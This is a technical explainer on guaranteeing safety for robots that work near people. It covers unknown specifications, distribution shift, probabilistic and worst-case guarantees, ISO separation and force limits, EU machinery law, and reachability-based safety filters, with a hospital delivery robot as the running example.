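# Safe human-robot interaction when the specification is unknown and the data shift

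## What must be guaranteed, and what is unknown

Safe human-robot interaction means that robots move and work close to people without harming them. Industrial robots long worked behind fences, which provided most of the protection. A growing number of robots now work where fences can't be installed. At HCA Florida JFK Hospital, for instance, robots carry specimens, medications and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. These robots share corridors with patients, visitors and staff.

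The engineer responsible for a robot like this would like to guarantee that, under specified conditions, a given harm will never happen or will happen at no more than a specified rate. This is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the harms, and the people the robot meets will not behave quite like the people in its data. Methods in the field differ mostly in what they assume to deal with these two problems.

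### A robot in a corridor

Take a wheeled robot carrying a tray of medicines down a hospital corridor while a person walks towards it. The state, x, is everything about the scene that matters for what happens next: where both of them are, how fast they move, how wide the corridor is. At each time step the robot takes an action u_R (speed up, brake, steer) and the person takes an action u_H. The dynamics are the rule f that turns the present state and both actions into the next state:

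x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t))

The engineer controls only one of the two actions, the robot's. A policy is a rule for choosing the robot's action from the information the robot has. The nominal policy is the policy for making the delivery, before any safety correction.

A specification defines what the robot must achieve and what it must never let happen. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe formal languages for writing specifications. The two most useful operators in these languages are "always" and "eventually". The corridor robot must always keep clear of people, which is its safety requirement, and must eventually reach the ward, which is its task. The safety requirement defines a failure set, which contains the joint states of robot, person and surroundings that count as unsafe.

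To stay out of the failure set, a robot must act early. Suppose that the robot travels at 1 metre per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and cannot swerve, and that failure means touching a person while the wheels still turn. The robot needs 2 seconds and 1 metre to stop. Somebody walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time, so at any gap below 3.8 metres it is too late to brake, even though no contact has occurred. The safe set contains only the situations from which the robot can still avoid failure, so it excludes some situations that look harmless. Its size also depends on how the designers assume people will move. The necessary gap is 7 metres if they allow for someone running at 3 metres per second, but only 1 metre if they assume that everyone stands still at the sight of a robot.

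In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) use this control-theoretic approach to build a general theory of safety for chatbots as well as robots. They treat the interaction as a feedback loop in which each output of the machine changes what the person does next. They put the person's values in the objective, where they can be traded off against each other, and treat needs as hard constraints that must hold at every moment. Safety then means that the person's critical needs continue to be met. The failure set covers the person's internal state as well as the physical world, so psychological harm can count as failure even when nothing physical has changed. Since no sensor can measure the internal state directly, the machine has to use an inferred failure set, which contains the situations where someone may be coming to harm, given what the machine currently knows.

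### Three unknowns

The first gap is the definition of unsafe behaviour. A collision is easy to specify as a distance of zero, but alarming a frail patient is harder to specify because it depends on the patient, the robot's approach, the noise and the time of day. Even rules that people follow easily can be hard to turn into a formal specification. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the British Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. Learner drivers spend much of their training on what such a rule means in particular cases.

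Hospitals have similar unwritten limits, which a specification that mentioned only contact would omit. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) found that medical and post-partum units in one hospital, which had different patients, responded very differently to the same autonomous delivery robot. *Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric Rehabilitation through In-situ Design* (2017), citing the same research, reports that staff rejected delivery robots that interrupted them during more urgent work.

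Bajcsy and Fisac list four ways a machine can acquire a limit. Designers can set it as a rule for everyone, as workplace standards do. A model trained on broad data may supply it as common sense. The person concerned can state it, or the machine can infer it from how that person behaves. The last two matter most for the frail patient, whose limits differ from other people's.

The robot also doesn't know how this particular person will act. It has no access to the walker's intentions, and models learned from data can predict them wrongly with high confidence. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, tested such models on recordings of drivers on German motorways. They made the task easier by ensuring that the training data held near-identical situations for every test case, and by giving each model the driver's target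 lane. Even so, a Gaussian (bell-curve) model of the drivers' deviations was reliable only for events at least as common as one in a hundred. For rarer events, learned models often misjudged the probability by several orders of magnitude. The study covered drivers rather than pedestrians and predates the newest predictors, but the difficulty of estimating rare behaviour from finite data also applies to a person who suddenly turns round in a corridor.

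The remaining unknown is how future people and places will differ from those in the data. Participants in a design study, *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), said that hospital aisles narrow on busy days when gurneys line the walls, and that nurses sometimes walk sideways to get through. Calibration data collected only on quiet mornings would not include these conditions.

Solving any one of these problems does not solve the others. If the nurses had written a perfect list of harms, the walker might still turn to answer a call and step in front of the robot, and the list would not have helped to foresee it. If a perfect predictor gave her path for the next ten seconds and showed that she will pass the tray at a distance of 30 centimetres, the robot still would not know whether that distance frightens her. If the hospital could promise that next year's encounters will resemble last year's,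 the records might show that one walker in fifty stops suddenly, but not which one, or whether she stopped out of fear.

### Two ways for the data to shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced past data and the process that produces future data. It comes from two directions.

Exogenous shift has a cause outside the robot, such as a new ward, a winter in which more visitors wear heavy coats, or a group of new users. The robot could behave as before and still encounter different behaviour. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) concludes that results from one hospital deployment do not carry over to another unless the two have comparable workflows and resource structures.

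In interaction-driven shift, the robot causes the data to change because people react to it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car. Recordings of that scene are no longer representative once the car accelerates. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls this endogenous distribution shift.

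Improving the corridor robot can itself cause the data shift. Engineers record encounters at a cautious speed, find that people deviate little from their predicted paths, and conclude that the robot can pass closer and faster. At the new speed, people flatten themselves against the wall or step back into doorways, so the recordings no longer represent the encounters the robot has. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the effect is usually small while the robot keeps conservative margins. If so, the problem tends to appear when someone reduces those margins to save time.

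### Four kinds of guarantee

"Provably safe" can stand for four quite different promises. They differ in what they allow to go wrong.

The strongest covers the worst case over a stated set of behaviours:

for every human behaviour in the set, and at every time t, x(t) is outside the failure set

Bajcsy and Fisac's safe set contains every situation from which some robot policy avoids failure whatever the person does, within a bound on the actions that the designers consider possible. The guarantee is conditional, so a failure can happen only if a stated assumption is broken. For example, if the designers assumed that people move at walking pace, the guarantee no longer holds when someone breaks into a run. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call such strict guarantees a gold standard, but one that is often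 unattainable when the dynamics are unknown and the data shift.

A second promise gives a probability for one new encounter:

P(no failure in the next encounter) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the miss rate, the allowed probability of being wrong. Conformal prediction, a technique that turns past prediction errors into a safety margin, gives guarantees of this form if past and future encounters are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The probability is an average over people, so a robot that fails with 5 per cent of walkers may fail with every walker on crutches, if they are 5 per cent of walkers. The guarantee also applies to one encounter at a time. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) points out that failures may be correlated, so many can occur in a single afternoon.

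Both the size of α and the unit it applies to matter. Cheng and colleagues calculate that a robot with a failure probability of 0.001 in every 10 seconds would violate safety about once every three hours. Replanning can raise the total risk above the limit set for each plan. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (2017) describes a robot that always follows a plan with a collision risk below 0.3 but collides with probability 0.51, because it changes plans without counting the risk already taken. Two successive risks of 0.3 give the same figure, 1 − 0.7².

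The probability in the second promise also averages over the calibration data, as though the engineers collected fresh recordings before each encounter. In practice they collect one set and live with it. Binny and Dixit therefore use a stricter statement, with a confidence parameter δ for the chance that the set was unrepresentative:

P over calibration sets [ P(no failure in the next encounter, given this set) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

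Their formula can be applied to many hospitals that each record 99 encounters and use them to set a margin meant to hold 90 per cent of the time. The average across hospitals is 90 per cent, but in about one hospital in twenty the true figure is below roughly 85 per cent, and that hospital cannot tell from its own records. Under the stricter guarantee, every hospital widens its margin until at most a fraction δ of them fall short of the target. Margins can still fail at a rate of up to α in the hospitals that meet the target, and at an unknown rate in the rest.

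Last comes an average over time:

(1/T) × (number of time steps with a miss, up to T) → α as T grows

A miss here is a step at which the true outcome falls outside the predicted region, which need not mean a collision. A guarantee on the long-run miss rate is attractive because it does not require exchangeable data. The method widens its margin after each miss and narrows it otherwise, so the long-run rate meets its target even as people change. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) defines its safety target as a long-run rate of this kind. But if the corridor robot spends 95 per cent of its time far from anybody, a time average with α = 0.05 allows a miss at every step at which a person is near.

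Wu and colleagues call a related defect severity-blindness, because the standard update is the same after a near-miss as after a catastrophe. Their remedy helps by bounding average severity as well as average frequency, but both are still averages. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proves that, with a chosen confidence, the fraction of steps with excessive prediction error in a new run stays below a limit plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. This limits how many steps have excessive error but does not determine which ones.

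Ranking these guarantees by how well they hold under data shift gives a different order from ranking them by strength. The two probabilistic guarantees assume that future data will resemble the calibration data, and a new ward or a faster robot can invalidate them without any visible sign. A worst-case certificate still holds after either change, provided that people's behaviour stays within the stated bound. The time-average guarantee holds under almost any shift, but it is the least useful for a single patient in a single corridor.

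### Predictable in both directions

Engineers usually call a person predictable when the robot can anticipate what that person will do, but the word can also mean that the person can anticipate the robot. Abeywickrama and colleagues stress that people will trust a robot only if it is safe and they can see that it is, and that cooperation depends on a shared understanding between person and robot.

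The two senses affect each other. A robot that holds its course until the last safe instant and then brakes hard may satisfy every formula above, but the walker cannot tell that it will brake. She may freeze, or dodge to the side that the robot has just chosen. The robot's unpredictability makes her harder to predict. If the robot instead slows early and moves to one side of the corridor, it loses a second or two, but the walker will probably move more steadily.

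### Safety against the errand

Bajcsy and Fisac point out that if avoiding failure were enough, one could leave the robot switched off. Once a robot is in use, even standing still can cause harm. A participant in *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* recalled instantly disliking a campus robot that blocked a narrow pavement and forced pedestrians onto the grass. In a hospital, a stationary robot might block a porter with a stretcher.

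Stricter safety guarantees make it harder for the robot to do its task, because covering rarer behaviour requires wider margins. When Cheng and colleagues drew a region meant to contain a car's future path in all but about one case in ten million, it extended into the neighbouring lanes, where other cars would need to drive. The corridor has less room to spare. If it is 2 metres wide, a 60-centimetre-wide robot that must keep 1 metre of clearance can never pass a walking person, even if both try to make room.

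Roboticists call a method conservative if it forbids much that would have been harmless, and permissive if it forbids little beyond what is truly unsafe. A safety filter can make a method more permissive by overriding the robot's nominal policy only when safety would otherwise be lost. Another way is to learn more about the person, which shrinks the set of behaviours the robot must guard against. This second approach gives the robot more freedom by relying on an assumption about people, so the safety guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

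## Fixed safety rules for shared workspaces

Industrial safety engineers mostly rely on fixed limits rather than learning about individual people. Before the robot starts work, they decide what counts as unsafe, express it as a distance or force that an inspector can measure, and design the workplace around that limit. The robot then doesn't need to model what a particular worker wants or fears. This approach doesn't protect against harms the engineers left out, and it gives less protection to people whose bodies or movements don't fit the engineers' assumptions.

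### From fences to shared space

The oldest rule is to keep people out of a robot's reach while it moves. A fence keeps them out, and a switch cuts the power if somebody opens the gate. The person's intentions then hardly matter, but people sometimes get past fences. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* describes the death in 1981 of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant. Opening the fence would have cut the power, but Urada climbed over it, and the robot's arm crushed him. The article reports that at least 61 people died in this and similar ways in the United States between 1992 and 2015.

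A fence also stops people and robots from working on the same part. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers industrial robots in ISO 10218, whose Part 1 deals with the robot itself and Part 2 with the complete installation. In 2016 it added a technical specification for shared workspaces, ISO/TS 15066. A3's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, from an American automation trade association, lists four techniques:

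- In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in its space.
- In hand guiding, the person leads the robot by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring lets both move as long as they stay far enough apart.
- Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard it can be.

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), Part 2 absorbed the whole of ISO/TS 15066 and made previously recommended methods mandatory. Rocking Robots reports that Part 2 grew from 72 to 223 pages. The new editions also replace the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", according to the automation supplier IDEC. The change makes sense because even a slow, lightweight arm can injure someone if it is fitted with a knife.

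### How far apart is far enough

Speed and separation monitoring depends on one number, the protective separation distance. If the gap falls below it, the robot must slow down or stop. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, give guidance on the method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* reproduces the sum from ISO/TS 15066:

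S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers until the robot has stopped. S_r is the distance the robot travels before it reacts, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for how far a person may reach into the monitored space before the sensor detects them. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* replaces the first three terms with speeds and times. Let v_h and v_r be the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, t_r the reaction time and t_s the braking time. A robot that brakes evenly averages half its initial speed while it stops, so:

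S_p = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + ½ v_r t_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a robot arm moves at 1.0 metre per second towards a person who walks at 1.6 metres per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm takes 0.4 seconds to brake, and the allowances for intrusion and measurement error total 0.17 metres. The person covers 0.8 metres in the half-second before the arm stops. The arm travels 0.1 metres before it reacts and 0.2 metres while braking.

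0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.17 = 1.27 metres

Most of this distance comes from the person's walking, so slowing the robot helps mainly because a slow robot stops sooner. At 0.25 metres per second, the same brakes stop it in 0.1 seconds, and the required distance falls to about 0.53 metres. A robot that slows as someone approaches can therefore keep working at distances where a faster one would have to stop.

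This worst-case guarantee assumes a single speed for the person. ISO 13855, a separate standard on safety distances, uses an approach speed of 2 metres per second in some cases, according to Motion and Mechatronics, which would raise the gap in the example to 1.47 metres. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need a gap of 1.97 metres.

The robot's own figures need the same scrutiny. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that engineers must use validated reaction times that account for the software's slowest run and hardware faults. If a learned person detector usually responds in 0.1 seconds but occasionally needs 0.3, the distance in the example must be based on the slower time, which gives 1.79 metres. The calculation has no term for a person the detector misses altogether.

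The corridor robot takes 2 seconds to brake from 1 metre per second, so the formula gives 4.63 metres with the same reaction time and allowances. On a busy ward somebody will be that close most of the time, so the robot would spend much of its day moving slowly or standing still. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* points out that automated vehicles and other robots also enter the workspace, and a system that cannot tell them from people has to slow down for them too.

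### How hard a robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting assumes that contact will sometimes happen. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that under ISO/TS 15066, unintended contact must not stress the body beyond the onset of pain, and even slight injuries are unacceptable. The specification gives limits for 29 places on the body and distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part, from transient contact, in which the body part can move away. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* puts the typical force needed to cause pain about twice as high for a brief impact as for pinching.

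Engineers must then convert a force limit into a speed limit. A simple model treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. The energy of the collision is ½μv², where v is the speed of approach and μ is the effective mass, which combines the masses of the robot and the body part. A spring that pushes back with force F has absorbed F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

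v_max = F_max / √(μk)

If the limit is 200 newtons, the effective mass 10 kilograms and the stiffness 25,000 newtons per metre (all made-up figures), the robot may move at 0.4 metres per second. Halving the stiffness raises this to about 0.57. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) concludes more generally that a robot can move faster near body regions that are softer or tolerate more force.

The table lists F_max for 29 body locations, but the evidence behind these limits is limited in scope. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) reports that researchers in its project to map pain thresholds pressed an instrument against 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 until they felt pain. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the instrument had a small, angular plunger, so the results apply to clamping by a narrow part rather than to every kind of blow. The first limits for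 other contacts came from searches of the injury literature. DGUV noted in 2019 that most of the limits were provisional when ISO published them.

Later experiments have begun to fill the gap. *A Statistical Model* describes tests on 112 people at 28 body locations, in which the force was gradually increased until it felt slightly painful. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some body regions, so a single limit protects them unequally. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 healthy men, pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, but the maximum the men could bear was above them. Very few of those who reached that maximum had even minor bruises. On this evidence, the limits protect healthy men better against injury than against pain.

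Part of the explanation may be statistical. The same study uses the third quartile of the measured thresholds as the representative value and reports that ISO/TS 15066 does too. Three quarters of the people tested have thresholds at or below that value, so a limit set there would be at least slightly painful for most of them.

According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 edition of Part 2 requires the force-limiting method but puts the table of limits in an "informative" annex, which is not binding. This leaves room for better limits but does not provide them for frail patients, whom tests on healthy adults cannot represent. Using the table on a hospital ward would involve an exogenous distribution shift, even if the robot and its software stayed the same.

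### Work that the rules do not cover

The corridor robot falls outside ISO 10218-2, which excludes healthcare, service robots that the public can access, and hazards from the movement of robots on mobile platforms (ISO, 2025). An engineer can still use the separation formula for a delivery robot, since stopping distance is calculated the same way, but meeting the standard would not show that the robot is safe in a hospital.

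Some tasks also require touch. A robot that helps a patient to stand up has to start with a separation of zero and then push. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, warn that robots which only avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that useful collaboration becomes impossible. They propose a safety margin that adjusts to the person and the task:

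ρ = 1 − F / F_max

F is the contact force and F_max is the force allowed in that context. A push of 60 newtons has a margin of 0.5 if the limit is 120 newtons. For a patient whose limit is 50 newtons, the same push has a margin of −0.2, which is a violation. The formula is easy to compute if F_max is known, but for many patients it isn't. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of contact near a premature infant's head or airway, where general force limits are not enough and designers need specific evidence.

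Force is also only one way a robot can hurt somebody. Pagliarani and colleagues list sharp tools, heat, electricity and chemicals among the hazards that need separate criteria, and note that a fast, close approach can startle a person without touching her. The corridor robot could keep its distance and still spill a hot drink from its tray. Engineers can write a rule for each harm they think of, but the standard method does not reveal whether they have missed any.

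### When switching off is dangerous

The fixed rules share a fallback of stopping the robot and cutting its power when in doubt. This works for a wheeled cart with a low centre of mass. But a two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power can make one that was standing safely fall over.

Humanoid robots have brought this problem to public attention. In 2026 one danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Manufacturers told the newspaper they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, but few of these robots yet work close to people. Those that the American company Agility has placed in an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), enough to crush a person if the robot falls.

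The German company Neura Robotics says that its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as a knee joint that stops responding, and otherwise collapses onto itself. This safeguard depends on the robot being able to control its collapse after other parts have already failed. Dexmate, a Californian company, removes most of the fall hazard by using a wheeled base instead of legs and putting the battery and electronics in it.

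An ISO committee is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee chose this scope instead. ISO approved the project in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and publication is due around May 2028. Until then, manufacturers have no dedicated international standard for the risk of these robots falling. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lag behind the technology.

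### European law from January 2027

The law will take effect before that standard is ready. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Its exclusions do not mention delivery robots, so the corridor robot would probably fall under it. A package of changes to EU rules on artificial intelligence entered into force on 27 July 2026 but did not change the January 2027 date, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms.

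The regulation is broader than the workplace standards in some respects. It requires manufacturers to address psychological stress from interaction with a machine as well as the risk of contact, although it sets no numerical limit for stress. It also requires autonomous machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators. The requirements on stability and power are harder for a humanoid to meet. Machinery must be stable enough not to fall over, and an interruption of the power supply must not create a hazard. The regulation allows a stop that leaves the motors powered if the machine monitors the stop. If the state of the art makes a requirement unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close as possible to meeting it. These provisions could allow balancing robots onto the market, but they do not specify how much risk of falling is acceptable.

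The regulation still largely requires the specification to be fixed in advance when machines use machine learning. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Software-based safety systems must allow data on their safety decisions to be recorded, and these data must be kept for one year. The corridor robot could learn that a certain patient wants more space, but not to pass people more closely if that might endanger them.

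The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* also requires third-party assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and of machinery with such systems built in. It is unclear how many products this affects because the regulation does not define the term, as the consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out. The term may cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also the much more common models whose parameters stop changing once training ends. Under the narrow reading, a manufacturer could avoid this requirement by freezing the model, although a frozen person detector can still fail in a ward unlike its training data.

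The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the main technical duties for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must set out these more detailed requirements in amendments that apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, but the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements bind them from January 2027.

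## Safety filters that override an unsafe action

A safety filter checks each action just before the robot takes it, unlike workplace standards, which fix limits on distance and force before the robot starts work. The nominal policy proposes an action, and the filter calculates whether the robot could still avoid the failure set afterwards. If not, the robot takes a different action. Engineers can add a filter to almost any nominal policy, including a neural network they cannot inspect, because the filter only has to evaluate the proposed action.

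In *Safety and Uncertainty*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, Bajcsy builds a filter from a state, its dynamics, a failure set and an "opponent". The opponent stands for everything the robot doesn't control, such as another person, a push from outside or a floor whose friction is hard to model. Engineers set limits on what the opponent can do, then assume it will do the worst thing within those limits. We assume for now that they also have the right failure set.

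### Playing against the worst case

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating the safe set. It starts with a margin function g(x), which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the corridor robot, g can be the gap to the person while the wheels are turning. This margin describes only the present moment, so the method uses it to calculate a value function, V(x). V is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot acts as well as possible and the person acts as badly as possible:

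V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V(next state) }

The innermost step of the formula finds, for each robot action, the human response that leads to the lowest V. The next step picks the robot action with the best worst-case outcome. The last step takes the smaller of that result and the present margin, because the smallest margin over the whole encounter can't be larger than the margin now. The formula assumes that the person chooses after the robot, so it covers even someone who sees the robot steer left and steps left to meet it.

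The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. The corridor robot is simple enough to solve by hand. With the same brakes and walking person as before, it needs v² metres to stop from speed v, and the person covers up to 2.8v metres in that time. If the gap is d, then:

V = d − v² − 2.8v

At 1 metre per second and a gap of 5 metres, V is 1.2 metres, the space left when the robot has stopped. At a gap of 3 metres, g is still 3 but V is −0.8 metres, so the state is outside the safe set.

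Most problems have no such simple solution. A computer can instead set V equal to g at every point on a grid of states and apply the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each pass accounts for one more future time step.

The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 30 points along each dimension, a six-dimensional grid has 729 million points and needs about 3 gigabytes at 4 bytes per value. A seventh dimension raises this to 87 gigabytes and an eighth to 2.6 terabytes, which is why grid solutions stop at about six or seven dimensions. Even 30 points is coarse, with neighbouring points about 34 centimetres apart along a 10-metre corridor. Two cars need eight dimensions if each has two position coordinates, a speed and a heading. On open ground, engineers can reduce this to five by describing one car's position and heading relative to the other's, but walls and lane markings make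 the absolute positions matter again.

For larger problems, Bajcsy lists two learning methods. In self-supervised learning, a neural network adjusts its estimate of V until it approximately satisfies the formula at sampled states. In adversarial reinforcement learning, a robot policy and an opponent policy train against each other. Neither method needs a grid, but neither guarantees that V is accurate everywhere. A network's average error can be small even if its estimate of V has the wrong sign near the edge of the safe set, where accuracy matters most. If the network overestimates V by half a metre, the corridor robot at full speed will start braking at 3.3 metres instead of 3.8. Adversarial training may also never find the most dangerous human behaviour, which would make the estimate of V too high. Engineers can compensate by requiring V to stay above a positive number instead of zero,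 but to choose that number they need to know how large the errors can be.

### Changing the action as little as possible

The simplest filter leaves the nominal policy alone while V is clearly positive and switches to the safest available action, such as full braking, near the edge of the safe set. This can produce the late, hard stop that makes a robot difficult for people to anticipate. Bajcsy also describes a smoother filter, which chooses the permitted action closest to the nominal one:

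minimise ‖u_R − u_nom‖² over u_R, subject to Q(x, u_R) ≥ κV(x)

Here u_nom is the nominal action, and Q(x, u_R) is the lowest V the person can cause after the robot takes action u_R. The number κ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast V may fall. If κ is 0, the robot can use up its whole safety margin in one time step. If κ is 0.9, it can use at most a tenth of the remaining margin per step, so it slows down earlier and more gradually.

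A control barrier function applies the same idea in continuous time. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is at least zero in the states they want the robot to stay in. They then require the following for every human action within the assumed bound:

dh/dt ≥ −k h

The condition lets h fall no faster than k times its current value, so the limit tightens as h nears zero. If h starts at h(0) ≥ 0, it is still at least h(0)e^(−kt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative. The robot can usually check this condition many times per second without storing a grid, but the engineers have to find a suitable h and show that the robot always has an action that satisfies the condition.

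Suppose that the robot must keep at least 0.5 metres from a person. Let h = d − 0.5 and k = 1 per second. The gap shrinks at the robot's closing speed r plus the person's closing speed p, so dh/dt = −(r + p). The condition becomes:

r ≤ (d − 0.5) − p

The table gives the highest permitted robot speed for two assumptions about the person. A negative speed means that the robot must back away.

| Gap | Person may approach at 1.6 m/s | Person may approach at 0.5 m/s |
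|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.9 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.9 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 2 m | −0.1 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1 m | −1.1 m/s | 0 m/s |

At a gap of 2 metres, the robot must retreat at 0.1 metres per second under the first assumption but may advance at 1.0 metre per second under the second. Since the robot, the formula and the required clearance are the same in both cases, the assumed bound on the person determines how useful the robot is.

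Choosing the lower bound is risky, however. Suppose the engineers assume a walking speed of 0.5 metres per second, but the person walks at 1.6. If the robot starts 2 metres away and always moves as fast as the filter allows, the gap falls below 0.5 metres after about 0.9 seconds, even though the filter calculates correctly from the assumed speed.

The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose the robot's nominal speed is 1 metre per second, a person approaches at 1.6, and the filter uses the correct bound. The filter begins to slow the robot at a gap of 3.1 metres, where the formula requires a deceleration of 2.6 metres per second squared. The corridor robot can decelerate at only 0.5 metres per second squared, so h = d − 0.5 is not a valid barrier function for it. A function that includes the braking distance, as V does, avoids this problem.

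If every gap below 0.5 metres counts as a failure, anyone can cause a failure by walking up to a parked robot, and the robot may be unable to retreat if there is a wall behind it. The corridor robot's failure set therefore includes contact only while the wheels are turning.

A valid filter can still prevent the robot from finishing its task. If somebody stands talking in the corridor, the robot in the example stops 2.1 metres away under the higher speed bound and waits. Bajcsy describes a method that filters goals instead of actions. When the robot can't safely do what a person asked, it looks for a similar goal that it can achieve safely and suggests it, so it might offer to fetch a different bowl.

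### Assuming that people will brake

A worst-case filter has to allow for people who try to cause a collision. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) argue that this would force a robot to keep a very large distance from people. They propose a weaker requirement, which assumes that people act as they like while they can still be sure of avoiding a collision, and take a "backup action", such as braking, once they can't.

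The designer specifies a backup action for the robot and a set of backup actions for the person. In the main experiments, which simulated driving, the robot's backup action was to brake gradually without steering. The person could brake at anywhere from half that rate to the full rate while steering up to 18 degrees to either side. The method also assumes that people put avoiding a collision above every other goal and allow for the possibility that the robot will brake.

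At each time step, the filter makes the following check:

1. It predicts the next state if the robot takes its nominal action.
2. From that state, it calculates where the robot and person could end up if the robot brakes and the person takes any sequence of backup actions.
3. It permits the nominal action if none of these possibilities includes a collision and both come to rest within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, the robot brakes.

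The calculation uses ranges of positions, speeds and headings that contain every reachable state and some unreachable ones, so it may reject a safe action. Inala and colleagues prove that no collision will occur if the robot and the person both start at rest and the assumptions about the person hold.

In the corridor, this assumption would reduce the necessary gap from 3.8 metres to 2.4. If a person walking at 1.4 metres per second can be relied on to slow down by at least 0.7 metres per second squared, she stops within 2 seconds and 1.4 metres, and the robot needs another metre to stop. But if she is looking at her phone and keeps walking, she reaches the robot after about 1.1 seconds, while it is still moving at 0.43 metres per second.

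Inala and colleagues tested the filter on merging into a lane, crossing an intersection and turning left across traffic. They applied it to an aggressive controller that drove straight for its goal and ignored people. They compared the filtered controller with the same controller without the filter and with a hand-built planner that tried to avoid people, assuming they would keep their current velocity.

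In 100 simulations with artificial drivers, the unfiltered controller was very often unsafe. The hand-built planner was safer but much slower, and some of its runs were still unsafe. The filtered controller was safe in every run and took only slightly longer than the unfiltered one.

The results were less favourable when 18 people controlled the other car from a keyboard. The filtered robot was still much faster than the hand-built planner, but the planner was somewhat safer. The simulated robot moved exactly as its model predicted, so if the software correctly implemented the proof, the unsafe runs must have come from people who broke the proof's assumptions. Inala and colleagues had made the filter as aggressive as possible while keeping it safe with artificial drivers. Real drivers behaved differently, which is an exogenous distribution shift. The test was also demanding, because the researchers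 asked participants to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot.

A more cautious set of backup actions would cover more people. The designer could assume that people brake less hard, for example, but the robot would then have to brake more often. In a hospital, the designer might have to allow for people who can't stop quickly, such as a porter pushing a heavy bed or a patient with poor balance. Most of the benefit disappears if the set also has to cover people who don't react at all.

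The assumption also affects who gives way. In one simulated crossing, the robot went first because it could count on the human driver to brake slightly. That may be reasonable between two cars, but a hospital probably doesn't want a delivery robot to make frail patients stop for it. The guarantee only rules out collisions, so the hospital would need a separate rule about priority.

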